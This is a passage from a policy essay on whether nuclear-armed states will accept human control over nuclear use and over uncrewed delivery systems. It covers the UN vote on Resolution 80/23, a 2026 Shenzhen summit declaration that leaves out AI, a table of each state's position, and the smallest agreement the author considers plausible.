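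- urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming this, and to report voluntarily on how they carry them out;
- calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament forums;
- puts the subject on its agenda again for the session that began in 2026.

None of the paragraphs mentions a missile, bomber or torpedo. The closest is the second, under which command systems should not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". This might cover an uncrewed bomber whose software could release a weapon after losing its radio link, if the bomber's computer counted as part of the command system. A state that read the paragraph more narrowly could send the same bomber on patrol and say it complied.

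The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. According to the United Nations, six nuclear-armed states voted against (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel), as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records that the draft had passed about a month earlier in the First Committee, where member states deal with disarmament, by 115 to 8, again with 44 abstentions.

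*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, summarises nuclear-armed states' objections to the resolution. Russia said it was premature for the Assembly to consider the issue before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text left out the ways AI might improve nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that the resolution missed risks outside NC3 and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states run their command systems and what they disclose about them. The paper gives no reasons for India, Israel or North Korea.

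### Whether they refused the rule or the forum

The votes are weaker evidence of opposition to human control than they look. The resolution's preamble quotes the Biden-Xi affirmation and a similar promise by France and Britain. Of the four governments quoted, three voted against the resolution and one abstained. They are very unlikely to have objected to their own words, and the United States repeated its pledge to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference a few months later.

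The demand in the first paragraph is much wider than the pledges, though. A government may promise that a human will decide on nuclear use without accepting human oversight of every satellite, radar and relay that informs the decision. The complaint about AI's benefits also has some merit, because the preamble mentions useful applications only in disarmament, such as verification. Switzerland voted for the resolution but thought it should have included more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

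Egypt took the opposite view at the same meeting. Its delegate said Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition in an attempt to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which had not supported it anyway. He also said the risks ran through the "entire lifecycle of nuclear weapons", which would include the missile and its software. A text with that scope would have lost more votes, and China, India and Pakistan would probably have voted against it instead of abstaining.

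American opposition to United Nations rules on AI goes beyond nuclear weapons. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes a second resolution, on military AI in general, which mainly asked states to exchange views and arranged a three-day meeting for them to do so. The First Committee approved it by 166 to 5. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The American delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The other five nuclear-armed states did not vote against the resolution, so they seem less worried about discussing military AI at the United Nations than about discussing their own command systems there.

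That autumn the United States also voted against a proposal by Brazil and Norway for a group of scientific and technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. It said it shared the goal but objected to the cost and the process. This vote may matter more for delivery systems, because a rule on uncrewed platforms or targeting software would need inspection methods that do not yet exist, and the group could have begun to work on them.

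The same American statement contains a rare official complaint about weapons of this kind. The delegate called Russia's new nuclear systems "novel and destabilizing" and noted that Russia had tested Poseidon and its nuclear-powered cruise missile while the committee was in session. But he objected to Russia building new nuclear weapons, not to their lack of a crew, and he did not propose a rule on uncrewed or long-endurance weapons.

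Countries that reject nuclear weapons have not asked for a rule on delivery either. The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 75 countries have ratified, ended their first review conference in December 2026 by appealing to the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, the parties' warning about AI concerned command, control, communication and early-warning systems. In a separate passage about modernisation, they expressed alarm at the development of new types of nuclear weapons, which would include Poseidon.

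### What the three leaders signed at Shenzhen

If the nuclear powers objected mainly to the forum, they should have found it easier to agree among themselves. Xi, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, in southern China, on 19 November 2026. No state without nuclear weapons took part.

Expectations had risen eight days earlier, when the South China Morning Post reported, again from unnamed sources, that the three governments had been negotiating for weeks about AI in nuclear command and control. *China, EUA e Rússia negoceiam acordo sobre uso de IA em*, Diário de Notícias' account of the story, says the proposals included a commitment to human control over nuclear use and a joint statement against nuclear war. Negotiators might also agree to notify one another of missile launches and to ban cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. *미중러, 선전 APEC서 핵무기 AI 통제 논의, 3국 정상회담 의제 조율*, a Korean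 account of the same report by 최, adds that the working teams discussed the use of AI in "core weapon systems". This phrase is the only hint that the talks may have gone beyond NC3, and it is vague and has been translated.

The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), as published by Global Times, covers four points: reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear risk. On the last point, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The text does not mention artificial intelligence, human control or any delivery system.

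Reuters found no arms control commitments in the peace declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report that the dialogue has no timetable. Putin conceded afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. The three countries had already agreed to its sentence about nuclear war, along with Britain and France, in January 2022. Trump did say that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), but he was talking about AI in general and did not include Putin.

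Russian reluctance is the most likely reason for the missing sentence on human control. The United States and China had already made that promise, but Russia has never publicly joined them. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* says Moscow was wary of formal restrictions on command systems because they could limit its military freedom of action. Other explanations are possible. The same newspaper had announced an agreement too early in 2023, so its sources may have exaggerated again. Preparations for the summit were also going badly. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by RBC-Ukraine, reported that Beijing wanted a scripted summit with prepared statements, while Trump's team wanted a looser conversation.

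Whichever explanation is right, Shenzhen weakens the argument that the nuclear powers refuse only because of the forum. One of the newspaper's sources had called AI in nuclear command a relatively easy subject, because an agreement would not require anyone to change policy much. Yet with only two other nuclear powers present, Russia still did not sign the promise it had said the nuclear powers should discuss first. Коммерсантъ reports that Russian officials have repeatedly said the world will need agreements limiting AI, but it is hard to find a specific limit that they have accepted.

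### Where each state stands

The table gives each state's vote on Resolution 80/23, the reason RSIS reports for it, and what the state has said or done that is relevant to delivery systems. Some of the information in the last column comes from documents and statements described in earlier sections.

| State | Vote | Reason | On delivery systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Text omits AI's benefits for NC3 | Calls Russia's new weapons destabilizing, proposes no rule |
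| Russia | Against | Premature at the United Nations | Is building Poseidon; once offered separate talks on its new weapons |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the Western reason | Wants "relevant" weapon systems under human control |
| Britain | Against | Same as the United States | No known position |
| France | Against | Same as the United States | No known position |
| India | Abstained | None known | Wants any framework on autonomous weapons to exclude uncrewed vehicles |
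| Pakistan | Abstained | Misses risks beyond NC3, ignores national differences | No specific proposal known |
| Israel | Against | None known | Silent |
| North Korea | Against | None known | Kim Jong Un wants AI in nuclear torpedoes |

Britain and France would give up the least under a limit on uncrewed nuclear platforms. Neither is known to be developing one, and both have already promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Their silence on such a limit probably reflects caution and loyalty to the American position more than any plan to build these weapons.

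Pakistan was the only nuclear-armed state to complain that the resolution was too narrow. RSIS does not say which risks Pakistan meant, but it may have been thinking of conventional drones and sensors that could find its missiles, since India's conventional forces are larger than its own. If so, Pakistan would have reason to support a stand-off rule. Its other complaint, about differences in what states disclose, suggests that it would resist inspections.

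Israel has a particular reason to stay silent, because it has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons and could not promise to keep crews on nuclear-armed aircraft without admitting that it has them. North Korea's vote and Kim's instructions to his engineers suggest that it would not agree to a limit either. An agreement that required both countries to join would take a very long time to reach.

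### China's objection to arms control

Beijing refuses three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller. China has an estimated 600-plus warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. China wants the other two to make substantial cuts before it accepts limits. Moscow can meanwhile present itself as willing to talk. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said before the summit that Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament and that China opposed putting it on the agenda, according to Коммерсантъ's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ в*.

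The argument about numbers is reasonable against a treaty that caps warheads, but weak against a ban on a kind of delivery system. A ban on uncrewed nuclear bombers would set the same limit of zero for every country, so China would not be accepting a permanent disadvantage. Nor would it have to declare how many warheads it has.

China could still object for other reasons. With its smaller arsenal, it might gain more from uncrewed submarines or bombers than the United States, which has a large fleet of missile submarines. Inspectors would visit bases whose secrecy helps protect a small force. Beijing may also worry that an agreement on one kind of weapon would lead to demands for agreements on the rest. These concerns are stronger objections to inspections than to a pledge.

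China has been more willing to discuss AI than its arsenal. In May, before an earlier meeting between Trump and Xi, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that the two governments use this willingness to discuss AI errors and escalation more broadly, and add AI emergencies to their crisis communication plans. It noted that the American summit team had already raised the idea of an AI hotline. The AI dialogue the two governments agreed on in September gives them a forum for this work. The dialogue has no enforcement mechanism, but a hotline relies only on both sides wanting to use it.

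Xi went a little further at Shenzhen, proposing regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism among the three powers. A government that had lost contact with an uncrewed aircraft could use such a channel to warn the others before the aircraft came within range of their radar. This would address one danger of uncrewed delivery systems without limiting the systems themselves, and no government would have to admit in advance to having such an aircraft.

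### The smallest plausible agreement

Notification of missile launches is probably the easiest step. 최 reports that Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies named it as the most realistic area for a practical result at Shenzhen. China had drawn criticism in July 2026 for test-firing a missile from a nuclear-powered submarine without the usual advance notice. Moscow and Washington agreed in 1988 to notify each other of long-range ballistic missile launches, and Moscow and Beijing have had a similar agreement since 2009, but Beijing and Washington have none.

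Such notices would concern delivery vehicles directly, unlike any of the human-control texts. But the 1988 agreement covers only ballistic missiles, so Russia would have to agree to extend it before giving notice of a Burevestnik or Poseidon test. Notification also places no limit on what a state may launch once it has told the others.

Given the record, the smallest plausible limit is a joint statement by the United States, Russia and China that humans will decide on any use of nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing have each said this already, and Britain and France could sign without changing their policies. Russia would have to change its position, but it would give up little, because Poseidon and Burevestnik would both be allowed as long as people ordered the attack. The Kremlin's reported worry about freedom of action may therefore have less to do with these two weapons than with automated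 retaliation systems such as Perimeter, or with a general dislike of signing away options without getting something in return. In that last case, the United States may have to offer Russia something on missile defence.

This would only be a launch-order rule. It would come closer to limiting delivery systems if the three governments added a clause requiring a human order before any uncrewed platform releases a weapon, so that an order to take off would not be enough. The clause would not ban uncrewed patrols or require any state to scrap a weapon or admit inspectors. The United States would keep the option of flying the B-21 without a crew, but would have to say publicly what that option may be used for. China would have to discuss weapons as well as the decision to use them, which its older wording about "relevant weapon systems" might make easier.

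No government is known to have proposed such a clause, so it is much less likely than the bare statement, and Shenzhen showed that even the bare statement is not assured. A formal treaty is less likely still, because it would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. A ban on uncrewed nuclear platforms could begin more modestly, with the United States publicly promising to keep crews on its nuclear bombers and inviting China to do the same.
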